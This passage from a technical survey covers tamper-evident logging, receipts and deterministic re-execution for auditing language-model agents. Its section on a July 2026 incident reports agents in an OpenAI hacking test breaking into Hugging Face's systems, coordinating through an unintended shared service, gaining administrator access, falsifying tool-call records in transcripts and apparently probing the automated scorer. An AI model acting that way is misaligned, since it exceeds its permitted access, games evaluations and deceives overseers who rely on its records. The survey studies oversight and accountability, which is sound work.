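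Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, applies a similar idea to an agent's tools. Every tool call passes through a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools, which checks the call against a signed authorisation and logs the decision. The tools accept connections only from the proxy. However, an operator that runs both the proxy and the tools can open a second route to the tools, and an outsider cannot see how the tools are configured. An auditor therefore still has to trust the operator that the log is complete, contrary to Racioppi's conclusion. Racioppi also concedes that an operator can suppress records before the next outside timestamp, and suggests shorter intervals or joint signatures to prevent this. Mandato is still under construction. Its evaluation plan includes crashing parts of the system and checking that every tool call still has a log record, but there are no results yet.

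Attested hardware could make a second route harder to hide by showing that the program in front of the tools is known and unmodified. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this to future work.

### Measured costs

Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, takes a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. This covers extracting the call's text, sending it to the checking service and back, classifying it and applying the policy. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, 5% took longer than 14.7 milliseconds and 1% longer than 23.1. Aegis also signs its records and links them in a hash chain, but the median combines too many steps to show how much time protecting the log takes by itself.

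Bindschaedler and colleagues measured that price more directly by adding one layer at a time to Agent Flight Recorder. Their software groups entries into batches, which they call epochs, and computes a Merkle root M_t for each. It then links the batches:

R_t = H(M_t, R_{t−1})

R_t goes onto a public blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and no single party can easily rewrite. As the outside witness, the blockchain receives only the 32-byte value and a reference to the previous one. The operator keeps the entries and can encrypt their contents. An inclusion proof for one entry in a batch of 100 needs seven hashes and R_{t−1}, or 256 bytes in total.

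The main tests used artificial workloads of 10,000 events. Bindschaedler and colleagues altered the log at ten positions for the tampering tests and created a second branch of the history for the split-view test.

| Protection | Median time per event | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions found | Split views found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text log | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% |
| Structured entries | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% |
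| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 0% |
| With Merkle roots | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 0% |
| With blockchain | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% |

The hash chain adds about 42 microseconds to the structured log, roughly a 200th of Aegis's total. Most of the extra storage comes from the structured fields, such as who approved an action and which agent delegated it. About one event in a hundred takes around 30 milliseconds because it closes a batch and the software has to sign a blockchain transaction. An operator could do the signing in the background. On 38 events from five real coding runs, the full system added about 14 microseconds to the 2.4 that a plain log took.

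The detection rates overstate how well the log is protected against its own administrator. The chain missed only changes to the final entry, which no later hash covers, so the simulated attacker must have changed entries without recomputing the hashes after them. The library's administrator would recompute them, and neither the chain nor a Merkle root stored on the library's own machine would then reveal the change. Only the values on the blockchain constrain such an administrator. The split-view result follows almost directly from the test's design, because the test compared the second branch with values already published for the first.

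Bindschaedler and colleagues designed the system for an attacker who takes over the agent's machine at some point. Values published before the takeover protect the earlier entries, but nobody can trust what the machine writes afterwards. A dishonest operator controls the machine from the start, so the blockchain can only commit the operator to whatever they chose to write.

Publishing a value after every 100 events would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheaper network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These estimates multiply the computing work measured in 100 transactions on a test network by assumed fees. At one event per second, the operator would have at most 100 seconds to rewrite an entry before its batch closes. Batches of ten events would cut this to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

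These times assume a steady stream. If a chair purchase produces only 40 events, its entries could wait in an open batch until the library next buys something. A small operator should close the batch at the end of each run, which would cost about a quarter of a cent.

Observers must still trust the library to tell them which blockchain account belongs to it. If it secretly used two accounts, it could again show different logs to different people. But if one account posts two conflicting values for the same batch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. The blockchain also holds only hashes, so if the operator loses or withholds the entries, the resident can prove that a log existed but cannot read it.

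Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that, of five options, only a public blockchain lets strangers settle a dispute without first agreeing whom to trust. They compared the designs on paper and did not build or test the alternatives. They accept that a public log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties already agree on an auditor. A few local witnesses would probably be enough for a town library.

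### Where the standards stand

The agent-logging drafts described here are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets technical standards for the internet. No IETF working group has adopted them, and each expires after six months unless its authors replace it.

Kühlewind, of Ericsson, and Birkholz, of the research institute Fraunhofer SIT, published the current version of their architecture on 7 September 2026. It is meant as an informational document, so it will not be a standard even if the IETF publishes it. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) had asked for a session to form a working group on the subject, but the IETF declined on 6 July.

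*The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 28 July 2026) is the proposal closest to public recomputation. It defines signed, hash-chained records of agents' actions. A third party should be able to recompute every verdict (valid, invalid or unverifiable) using only the signed data and a published key. A fixed set of test records lets developers of separate checking programs show that their results agree byte for byte.

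*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026, revised in August) proposes a log format with required fields for the agent's identity, the kind of action and the outcome. The format uses JSON, a common text format for data, and includes a hash chain. Signatures are optional, so a log could follow the format and still be rewritten by anyone with access to the file. Msebenzi lists Headless Oracle as an affiliation and Sharif lists CyberSecAI Ltd.

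The IETF does have a finished specification for the more general problem of making signed statements publicly checkable, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). The working group's page, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, lists it as a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF standards track. The specification covers supply chains in general, and the page mentions a draft on receipts for agent sessions only among related documents.

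Kühlewind and Birkholz want to reuse this design for agents' records. In the first version of *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), they wrote that once a record was in such a log, nobody could show an auditor an inconsistent history. If one party runs the log, this is true only when auditors compare checkpoints or rely on witnesses.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, hosts the *Agentic Integrity Verification Specification Community Group*, which works on the same problem. Anyone can join a W3C community group, and the groups' reports are not W3C standards. This group has a version 1.0 specification as a starting point for discussion, and it wants records that any party can verify without network access or outside infrastructure. A resident could then check a downloaded file offline, but the file alone cannot show whether the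 library rebuilt the chain last night or gave the auditor a different one. To detect either, the resident still needs a checkpoint from someone other than the library.

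## Recording how several agents influence one another

So far the library has run all three agents itself. Suppose it now hires the price-checking agent from an outside company, which keeps that agent's log on its own server. Both logs are complete, and neither owner has altered an entry. A resident puts them side by side and sorts the entries by time:

| Time in the log | Log and entry | Event |
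|---|---|---|
| 10:03:50 | Buyer 11 | Receives the three quotes |
| 10:04:10 | Price-checker 21 | Sends the three quotes |
| 10:04:30 | Buyer 12 | Orders 30 chairs from supplier A |
| 10:04:40 | Price-checker 22 | Sends a correction: A now charges 46 euros |
| 10:04:55 | Buyer 13 | Receives the correction |

The quotes' recorded arrival times are 20 seconds earlier than their sending times, so the library's clock must be at least 20 seconds behind the company's. Adding 20 seconds to the buyer's times moves the order to 10:04:50. By then the company had sent the correction, but it had not arrived. At the new price of 46 euros, A was no longer the cheapest supplier, because B charged 44. The resident therefore needs to know whether the buying agent had the new price when it ordered.

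The two owners may not help resolve conflicts between their logs. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel point out in *Practical accountability for distributed systems* that each administrator can observe and control only their own machines, and that business competitors may be reluctant to share information. The company could insist that its correction arrived before the order, and the library that it arrived later or never. The logs can also conflict in content, because each has its own copy of the price-checker's output, which is the buyer's input. If the company's copy of the quotes gives 41 euros for A and the library's gives 43, at least one record is false, but the logs alone don't show which.

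### Causal order and signed receipts

Causal order, which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined in 1978, does not depend on clocks. Event a comes before event b if

- a and b are in the same agent's log and a is the earlier entry, or
- a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, or
- a chain of such steps leads from a to b.

If no chain connects two events in either direction, they are concurrent, and neither could have influenced the other through the recorded messages. In the chair purchase, a chain runs from the price-checker sending the quotes (price-checker 21) to the buyer receiving them (buyer 11) and then placing the order (buyer 12). The order is concurrent with the price-checker sending the correction (price-checker 22). A chain shows only that one event could have influenced another, since an agent can receive a message and ignore it.

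Signed receipts let an outsider confirm this order. Before the price-checker sends the correction, its software writes the message to its own log as entry 22. It signs the entry number and the current value of its hash chain, and attaches the signature to the message. The buyer's software verifies the signature and logs the message as entry 13. It then returns an acknowledgment with its own signed entry number and chain value, so each side has a signed statement from the other.

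The buyer's chain value at entry 13 depends on every earlier entry, including the order at entry 12. The company therefore holds the library's signature on a history in which the order came before the correction. If the library later deletes the correction or moves it to entry 20, its log will no longer match what it signed. If the correction had been entry 12 and the order entry 13, the same receipt would prove that the buyer's software had the new price before it ordered.

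The company can pass the receipt to the resident, who can verify the signature without trusting the company. *TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025), a design for secure network hardware, calls this transferable authentication. The design also prevents a machine from making conflicting statements to different machines (non-equivocation), which signatures alone can't do.

A receipt is also better evidence that the buyer had a message by the logged time than that it didn't have the message earlier. The library could hold back a message for a minute before logging it, and to everyone else this would look like a slow network. Even a receipt logged immediately shows only that the buyer's software had the message. To learn whether the new price was in the model's prompt when it chose a supplier, the resident still needs the logged prompt.

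### PeerReview

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) built *PeerReview*, a complete auditing system based on receipts of this kind, for networks whose machines belong to different owners. In one of their examples, machine B has 10 units of a resource, such as storage, to give out, but grants 5 to machine A and 8 to machine C at the same time. Each grant looks correct to the machine that receives it. B can even keep separate logs for A and C, each showing correct behaviour. A and C can discover the fault only if they cooperate.

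PeerReview calls the signed entry number and chain value together an authenticator. A and C forward the authenticators they receive from B to B's witnesses, a group of other machines in the network that check B. From time to time, each witness takes the authenticators with the lowest and highest numbers and requests every log entry in between from B. These entries must form one chain that contains the values in all the other authenticators. If B kept two logs, no single chain can contain all these values, and B's signatures prove the deception. The witness also extracts the authenticators that B received from other machines and sends them to those machines' witnesses, in case B withheld them to protect a partner.

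If B has only one log, the witness still has to check whether B behaved correctly. It starts a reference implementation of B's program from a saved state in the log, feeds it the logged inputs and compares its outputs with the logged ones. Haeberlen and colleagues call this replay, although the reference program produces the outputs anew. In the example, the reference program grants 8 of its 10 units to C and makes A wait, but B's log shows a grant of 5 to A. This mismatch exposes B, and the witness can hand over the authenticator and the log segment as evidence so that any other machine can repeat the comparison. Nobody has to write separate rules for B, because the reference program defines correct behaviour.

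B might refuse to send its log. A witness can't distinguish refusal from a network fault, so it marks B as suspected, not exposed. The other machines can stop interacting with B until it answers, and a correct machine can remove the suspicion by answering.

Haeberlen and colleagues prove two guarantees, completeness and accuracy. Under completeness, if a machine breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct machine, every correct machine eventually exposes or permanently suspects at least one faulty machine involved. That machine may be an accomplice that passed the effects on, rather than the one that first broke the protocol. A machine that never acknowledges a correct machine's message also ends up permanently suspected. Under accuracy, no correct machine ever exposes or permanently suspects another correct machine. Completeness sets no deadline, so the chairs could be delivered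 before any faulty machine is exposed or suspected.

The guarantees depend on six assumptions:

1. The programs under audit are deterministic.
2. Messages between correct machines arrive if the sender repeats them often enough.
3. Nobody can break the hash function.
4. Each machine has a signing key tied to a unique identity, and nobody can forge its signature.
5. Every machine has access to a reference implementation of the others, which can save its state and restart from it.
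6. Among each machine and its witnesses, at least one is correct.

Even then, PeerReview detects only faults that affect messages to correct machines, and it can't verify what a machine reports about the outside world. The paper's example is a weather station that reports a gale as a light breeze. A price-checker that misreports what it read on a supplier's website poses the same problem.

The sixth assumption determines much of the cost. If up to 100 of 1,000 machines may be faulty, each machine needs 100 witnesses to be certain that one of the 101 is correct. The number of messages then grows with the square of the number of machines, which limits the system to hundreds of them. Accepting a small risk makes it much cheaper. Let φ be the largest fraction of faulty machines, N the number of machines and ψ the number of witnesses for each. The chance that all of one machine's witnesses are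 faulty is about φ^ψ. To keep the chance of this happening anywhere in the network down to P_f, the operators need

ψ = ln(1 − (1 − P_f)^(1/N)) / ln φ

With φ = 0.1, N = 1,000 and P_f = 0.001, this gives six witnesses instead of 100. The calculation assumes that faults occur at random. If all six witnesses belonged to the price-checking company, they would give the resident little more assurance than one.

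*Accountability and Reconfiguration* (Freitas de Souza, Kuznetsov and Tucci-Piergiovanni, 2021) says that the general method may require a lot of resources and suggests looking only for violations of what the system is supposed to achieve. In the paper's storage design, two users who receive incompatible results also obtain proof against every machine that signed both. Comparing results this way needs no reference program, which would be an advantage with language models, but it does not detect misconduct that produces no conflict.

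### Whole machines and the assumption that language models break

PeerReview has to be built into each application, so its users need the source code and a detailed understanding of it. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen et al., 2010) removed this requirement by auditing an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. The recording software logs messages as PeerReview does, along with every unpredictable input, such as a hardware interrupt. It records where in the program each interrupt arrived, since clock time is too coarse. An auditor can then start a trusted copy of the virtual machine and deliver the same inputs at the same points.

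The auditor doesn't have to trust the recording software. If the machine sent messages that no correct execution could have produced, the re-execution fails regardless of what the software logged. All 26 Counterstrike cheats that Haeberlen and colleagues examined had to run inside the virtual machine, where an audit would detect them. Recording slowed the game from 158 to 137 frames a second, added about 5 milliseconds to network delay and produced 148 MB of compressed log per hour.

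Only four of the 26 cheats were detectable no matter how a cheater rebuilt them. One example is unlimited ammunition, because no correct copy of the game can fire more shots than the player has. An aiming program, by contrast, can run on a separate device and send false mouse movements to the virtual machine. The game responds to them correctly, so the audit passes. In general, the audit accepts any behaviour that some set of local inputs could produce.

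A language-model agent violates PeerReview's first assumption, determinism, because the same logged inputs don't always produce the same output. If the witness includes the model in the reference implementation, an honest buying agent can choose A in the original run and B in the audit. PeerReview would then expose a correct agent, which its accuracy guarantee is supposed to rule out.

The operator can avoid this by logging the model's response as an unpredictable input, as an accountable virtual machine does with mouse movements. An honest agent then passes the audit, but so does one whose logged response was invented, as with any log that stores outputs. Completeness therefore covers only the code around the model.

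If the model is hosted, the fifth assumption also fails, because the witness has no reference copy of the weights. The other four assumptions don't concern the model, so receipts, single logs and the detection of split views work for language-model agents just as they do for other programs.

### Messages that cite other messages

Causal order can leave an observer with too much to read, because a busy buying agent may receive hundreds of messages before it makes a purchase. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) narrows the search by having each agent cite the messages it acts on. Every message contains its author, its content, the hashes of the cited messages, the effect the author intends and a signature. An observer can draw the record as a graph, with messages as points and citations as arrows, and follow the arrows back from a bad outcome. Du and Chen also use the graph to compute how responsible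 each agent was.

The buying agent's chair order would cite the price-checker's list of quotes and the planning agent's instruction, and the instruction would cite the librarian's request. If the order cites a hash that matches no message in the record, the observer knows that something is missing.

A citation is only an agent's claim about why it acted. Du and Chen treat it as an admission, but an agent can leave out a message that influenced it or cite one that did not. They also describe a harder case, in which a dishonest agent makes an innocent one a real cause of harm. Suppose the buying agent's operator programs it to order from an expensive supplier only when the planning agent's message is present, and to cite that message when it does. All signatures and citations are valid, and an honest re-execution confirms that removing the planning agent's message would have prevented the bad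 order. Audita therefore separates causal involvement from blame, and assigns blame only to an agent that broke one of its own registered duties.

Software, rather than the agent, could generate the citations by listing every message whose text entered the prompt. An observer could check this list against the logged prompt. This would stop an agent from omitting an input, but the list would often be long and would not show which message affected the agent's output.

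No citation scheme covers influence that bypasses the record. Du and Chen assume that agents influence one another only through the recorded channel. They acknowledge that anyone who audits only the record cannot see instructions passed by another route or changes to a shared environment. For example, the price-checker could edit a shared spreadsheet that the buying agent then reads, without any message passing between them.

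### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but many exchanged messages through a shared service that OpenAI had provided for another purpose. Investigators for both companies then had to work out which agents had done what without receipts or a citation graph.

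Hugging Face had only its side of the events. It used logs that the agents had left on an outside service for running code to rebuild about 17,600 actions, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. Willison (2026), *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, linked to the company's report of the same name on 28 July, and Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the report's main figures.

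The two companies did not connect their records until a week after the last of those actions. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own systems, but at first it found no link. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. The same account and the name of an OpenAI server also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. These matching identifiers linked the two sets of records, as receipts do in PeerReview, but they were there only by chance.

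METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used records from the agents' side: about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' runs, including their written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. The copy of the board held 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, which the team reassembled into more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack.

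With both sources, the team could trace messages from the agents that wrote them to those that read them. It found that one agent had acted as a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with the coordinator, sometimes through other agents. With a sample that small, the true share could be from about a sixth to a half. An observer with only one of those nine transcripts could see who had assigned the task, but not where it had originated.

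The records had several gaps:

| Missing record | What the team could establish |
|---|---|
| Time of each action | It estimated the times and tested its method on 20 exact ones from OpenAI |
| Parts of most transcripts | It searched for the origin of 100 sampled messages and concluded that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board |
| Messages on other channels | OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the messages sent through the shared service; some agents also used outside services |
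| The commands behind falsified entries | At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that an agent had falsified |
| Proof that nobody had edited the board | It saw no edit succeed but could not rule one out |

The falsified entries are the most serious problem for recomputation. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". The agent had arranged for a different command to run. Replay would miss this, but running the displayed command again would reveal it. METR found only small tests that were easy to spot, but more careful falsifications would have been harder to find.

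An outside commitment would have helped with the last gap in the table. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the systems running the service. If the service had sent a Merkle root to a witness every hour, the team could have compared the copy with the roots from 8 to 13 July.

Reliable identities would also have saved time. PeerReview requires a key for each participant, but the agents on the board chose their own names. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

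Logging every read and write on any service that several agents share, with a verified identity for each agent, is a more practical remedy than receipts between agents. Receipts would not have solved the main problem, because OpenAI had no reason to install them where it expected no messages. With the logs, an observer could connect the agent that left a text with the agents that read it, even if nobody had intended the service for communication. This would not cover services outside the operator's control.

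The two sides also reached different conclusions about the agents' motive. In the passage that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents' actions on Hugging Face's systems fit either explanation. METR had better evidence because it could read the agents' messages and reasoning, although their written reasoning is not conclusive.

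The investigation took three people six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They received the larger set of 1,196 transcripts only for the third visit. They published on 26 August, 44 days after the end of the period they examined. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used about $400,000 worth of model time, which OpenAI provided free. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, did most of the reading. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects other errors remain.

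METR worked as an appointed auditor. OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that no information important to its conclusions was lost, except where noted in the report. Outsiders can read the conclusions but cannot repeat the tracing because they do not have the transcripts.

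## Re-running a language model exactly

A signed receipt can prove that the buying agent sent an order to supplier A, but not that its model chose A. To test that, the resident has to run the model again, and a mismatch is evidence of a false record only if an honest record would have matched. Even with random sampling turned off, the same prompt can give different text. At temperature zero, a setting called greedy decoding, the software always picks the token with the highest logit, so the seed no longer matters, but the logits themselves can change slightly between executions.

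### Sums that depend on their order

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The common 64-bit format keeps about 16. Near 10^20, neighbouring values are 16,384 apart, so adding 1 has no effect, and the order of addition decides the result:

(10^20 − 10^20) + 1 = 1

10^20 + (−10^20 + 1) = 0

In the first line, the large numbers cancel before the 1 is added. In the second, −10^20 + 1 rounds back to −10^20, and the 1 is lost.

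Language models often use a much coarser 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next value after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders. If the two small numbers are added first, the BF16 result is 1.0078. If 0.0016 and 1 are added first, the result is 1, because each small number is lost to rounding when it is added on its own. The 32-bit format FP32 gives the same answer in both orders for these numbers. But FP32 only reduces the problem, and the sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 still depends on the order.

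### From a busy server to a different answer

A model computes a huge number of such sums for every token, usually on GPUs, processors with many cores that work in parallel. Small programs called kernels do the arithmetic, and the order in which they add the numbers depends on the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, attributes the varying output to this dependence. It rejects a common explanation, that cores finish in an unpredictable order and so change the order of addition, because the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, gives the same bits every time.

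Suppose the buying agent's request reaches a server that is also handling seven others. A kernel might then give each request's sum to a single core. When the resident repeats the request alone, using one core per request would leave most cores idle, so the kernel splits the sum among several cores and then adds their partial results. Adding the numbers in a different order changes the rounding, which shifts the logits slightly. If two tokens were almost tied, the model may now choose the other one. Each new token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the answer can change too.

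The server's load is one of the hidden arguments of F, even though none of the other users' text gets into the buying agent's answer. The person sending the request can neither see nor control that load.

Yuan and colleagues give an example of such a tie. In one answer, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another answer to the same question, "have" was more likely, at 46.65% compared with 46.64% for "know".

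### How often an honest record fails to match

Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". Two such runs would match at most 7.8% of the time, so a resident who demanded identical text would usually reject an honest record.

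Outputs also diverge quickly after the first changed token. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again on a server that grouped them into varying batches. The two answers to a request usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but most had almost no further stretch in common after it.

Differences in the text can also change a model's measured accuracy. Yuan and colleagues tested four models in 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. With greedy decoding in BF16, one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations. This was the largest figure for that test, and the two models not trained for long reasoning had standard deviations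 below two points. The researchers summarize the 9.15-point figure as "up to 9% variation", which a reader could mistake for the gap between the best and worst configurations.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, explain why long answers are so fragile. A token changes when rounding moves the gap between the two highest logits by more than the gap itself. In their data, the share of tokens with a gap below a small value x is roughly ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17. Only one direction of the shift reverses the order, so a shift of size Δ changes a token with probability

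p ≈ ½ρΔ

and changes an answer of L tokens with probability

1 − (1 − p)^L

Moving from one GPU type to another in BF16 shifted the gap by a median of 0.063. With ρ = 0.1, that gives a 27% chance of a different answer at 100 tokens and 96% at 1,000. FP32 reduces the shift to about 0.000018 between two of the GPU types, which lowers the chance at 1,000 tokens to about 0.1%. The calculation is rough because it treats every shift as equal to the median, but it shows that higher precision makes different answers rarer without ruling them out.

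### Fixing the order of addition

The direct remedy is a batch-invariant kernel, which adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels for the three operations that need long sums: normalisation, matrix multiplication, and attention (in which the model combines information from earlier tokens).

Attention is the hardest of the three. An ordinary kernel splits 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 if the GPU has room for four pieces, and into more, smaller pieces if it has room for more. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the piece size, for example at 256. It always splits the 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, so the order of addition stays the same.

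With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, a smaller Qwen3 model took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers under the usual settings. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced this to 42, about 60% longer than with the usual settings. Thinking Machines Lab had made little effort to optimise the kernels.

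The two leading open-source programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's version. Gond and colleagues, who were developing an alternative, found that the technique could make serving much slower. Their server produced 931 tokens a second with 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell to about 415 tokens a second.

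### Decode, verify and roll back

LLM-42, which Gond and colleagues introduced in January 2026, leaves the fast kernels in place and corrects their output afterwards:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens at full speed, in whatever batches the load produces.
2. A verifier runs the same model over those tokens again, always in a window of the same size.
3. The server keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, discards the rest and resumes from there.
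4. The user receives only tokens that have passed the verifier.

The verifier gives a stable result because most kernels keep the same order of addition for inputs of the same shape. It also takes little compute, because a model can process known tokens together (prefill) 10 to 100 times more efficiently than it can generate new ones one by one (decode). More than half of the requests needed no rollback. Requests that don't need exact repetition skip the verifier, so a library could use it only for purchases and run everything else at full speed.

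LLM-42 could also reduce the computation the resident has to do. The verifier's output defines the final answer, so the resident should be able to pass the logged tokens through the verifier without generating them again. The resident would need to use the same window size, kernels and type of GPU as the library's server.

### The rest of the server

Besides varying the batch size, a server may split a long prompt into chunks or reuse the KV cache from an earlier request that began with the same text. Agents benefit greatly from this reuse, since each step repeats most of the previous prompt.

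Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, published a definition in September that covers the whole system. Let W be a fixed configuration: the weights, the number formats, and everything about the software and hardware that can affect a value. Take two executions, T₁ and T₂, that both use W. In each, send a request with the same prompt and the same sampler state, meaning the state of the random-number generator. Write view_r(T) for the sequence of logits and tokens that request r receives in execution T. The system is deterministic if, for all such executions and requests,

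view_r₁(T₁) is a prefix of view_r₂(T₂), or the reverse

The shorter sequence must match the start of the longer one bit for bit, regardless of how the server scheduled the work. Because the sampler state is part of the input, the definition also covers sampling at temperatures above zero.

Qin and colleagues then tested how close vLLM and SGLang come to it. They compared complete sets of logits on one H200 GPU, varying the batch, the chunks, whether the model read or generated the same tokens, and whether it reused a cache. On Llama-3.1-8B, both of vLLM's batch-invariant configurations and one of SGLang's two deterministic configurations matched in all 784 comparisons. On Gemma3-4B, every production configuration had mismatches in every category. The table gives the number of matches for Gemma. FA3 and Triton are two implementations of attention.

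| Server and mode | Batch (of 296) | Chunks (of 90) | Prefill or decode (of 384) | Cache reuse (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, default | 81 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
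| Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

One cause of mismatched logits is that some attention layers cover only a window of recent tokens. FA3 uses the length of the longest request in the batch to determine whether to apply the window, which changes how it divides the sums. A long request from another user can therefore alter the buying agent's logits even in a mode called batch-invariant. A mismatch in the logits doesn't always change the text, because the same token may still be selected.

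The prefill column matters most to an observer, because a resident who already has the recorded answer can save time by feeding all of it to the model at once. The library's server generated that answer token by token. Even on Llama, the two methods matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons with SGLang's Triton configuration. With that configuration, a resident who wants exact logits has to regenerate the whole answer token by token.

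Vosti, the server that Qin and colleagues built, fixes its choice of kernels when it starts and reuses a cache only after checking that the tokens are exactly the same. A machine-checked proof covers the scheduling and the cache, and a separate program checks that the kernels keep the same order of operations. The proof still relies on the compiler and the GPU working as assumed. Vosti's results matched in all 5,488 comparisons that its developers ran across seven models. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but in a simulated agent workload it was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and both default modes. It runs on one GPU and doesn't yet support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, so it can't yet run the Qwen3 model in the Feynman test.

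### Does exactness survive concurrent requests?

Du and Chen, whose Audita system re-executes runs to find the cause of a bad outcome, write that concurrent batching destroys bitwise exactness even in batch-invariant modes. They therefore run their exact replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server.

The tests by Qin and colleagues support this claim for Gemma3-4B, where all four production configurations failed some of the batch comparisons, but contradict it for Llama-3.1-8B, where all four passed every one. The identical Feynman answers also count against a general rule, since the default kernels had produced 80 different answers to the same prompt. Concurrent batching can destroy exactness, but whether it does depends on the model and the attention kernel.

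Du and Chen may still be right about their own system. Qin and colleagues tested only batches of two, four and eight requests, on a single GPU. Du and Chen split each model across several GPUs, which must then add their partial results together. Gond and colleagues list ring-based all-reduce, a common way to do this, as sensitive to both the batch size and a request's position in the batch, which the single-GPU tests would not reveal.

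Using an idle server makes a resident's own runs agree with one another, but they may still differ from the library's original run, which may have taken place on a busy server. The resident's and library's results will match reliably only if the library also ran the model alone, which wastes most of the GPU's capacity, or if its software gives the same output under any load. Before promising exact re-execution, a library should repeat a sample of its own requests both alone and under realistic load. It should use the actual model and server settings, since passing the test with Llama is little evidence that Gemma will pass.

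### Agreement between different GPUs

Even a batch-invariant server can produce different results from the resident's computer if the two have different types of GPU. Software libraries use different kernels for each type. Nvidia's tensor cores, the circuits that speed up matrix multiplication, also round differently from one generation to the next, in ways Nvidia doesn't document.

ReproFuse, which Cooper and colleagues presented in September 2026, removes this dependence from the linear layers, the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation. It stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 inside the kernel. It uses the ordinary GPU cores instead of the tensor cores because the ordinary cores follow a published arithmetic standard and give the same bits for the same operation. ReproFuse sets the order of operations from the matrix dimensions alone. It also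 turns off autotuning, in which software times several kernels and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues tested an autotuner on three GPU types, it chose the same settings on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes.

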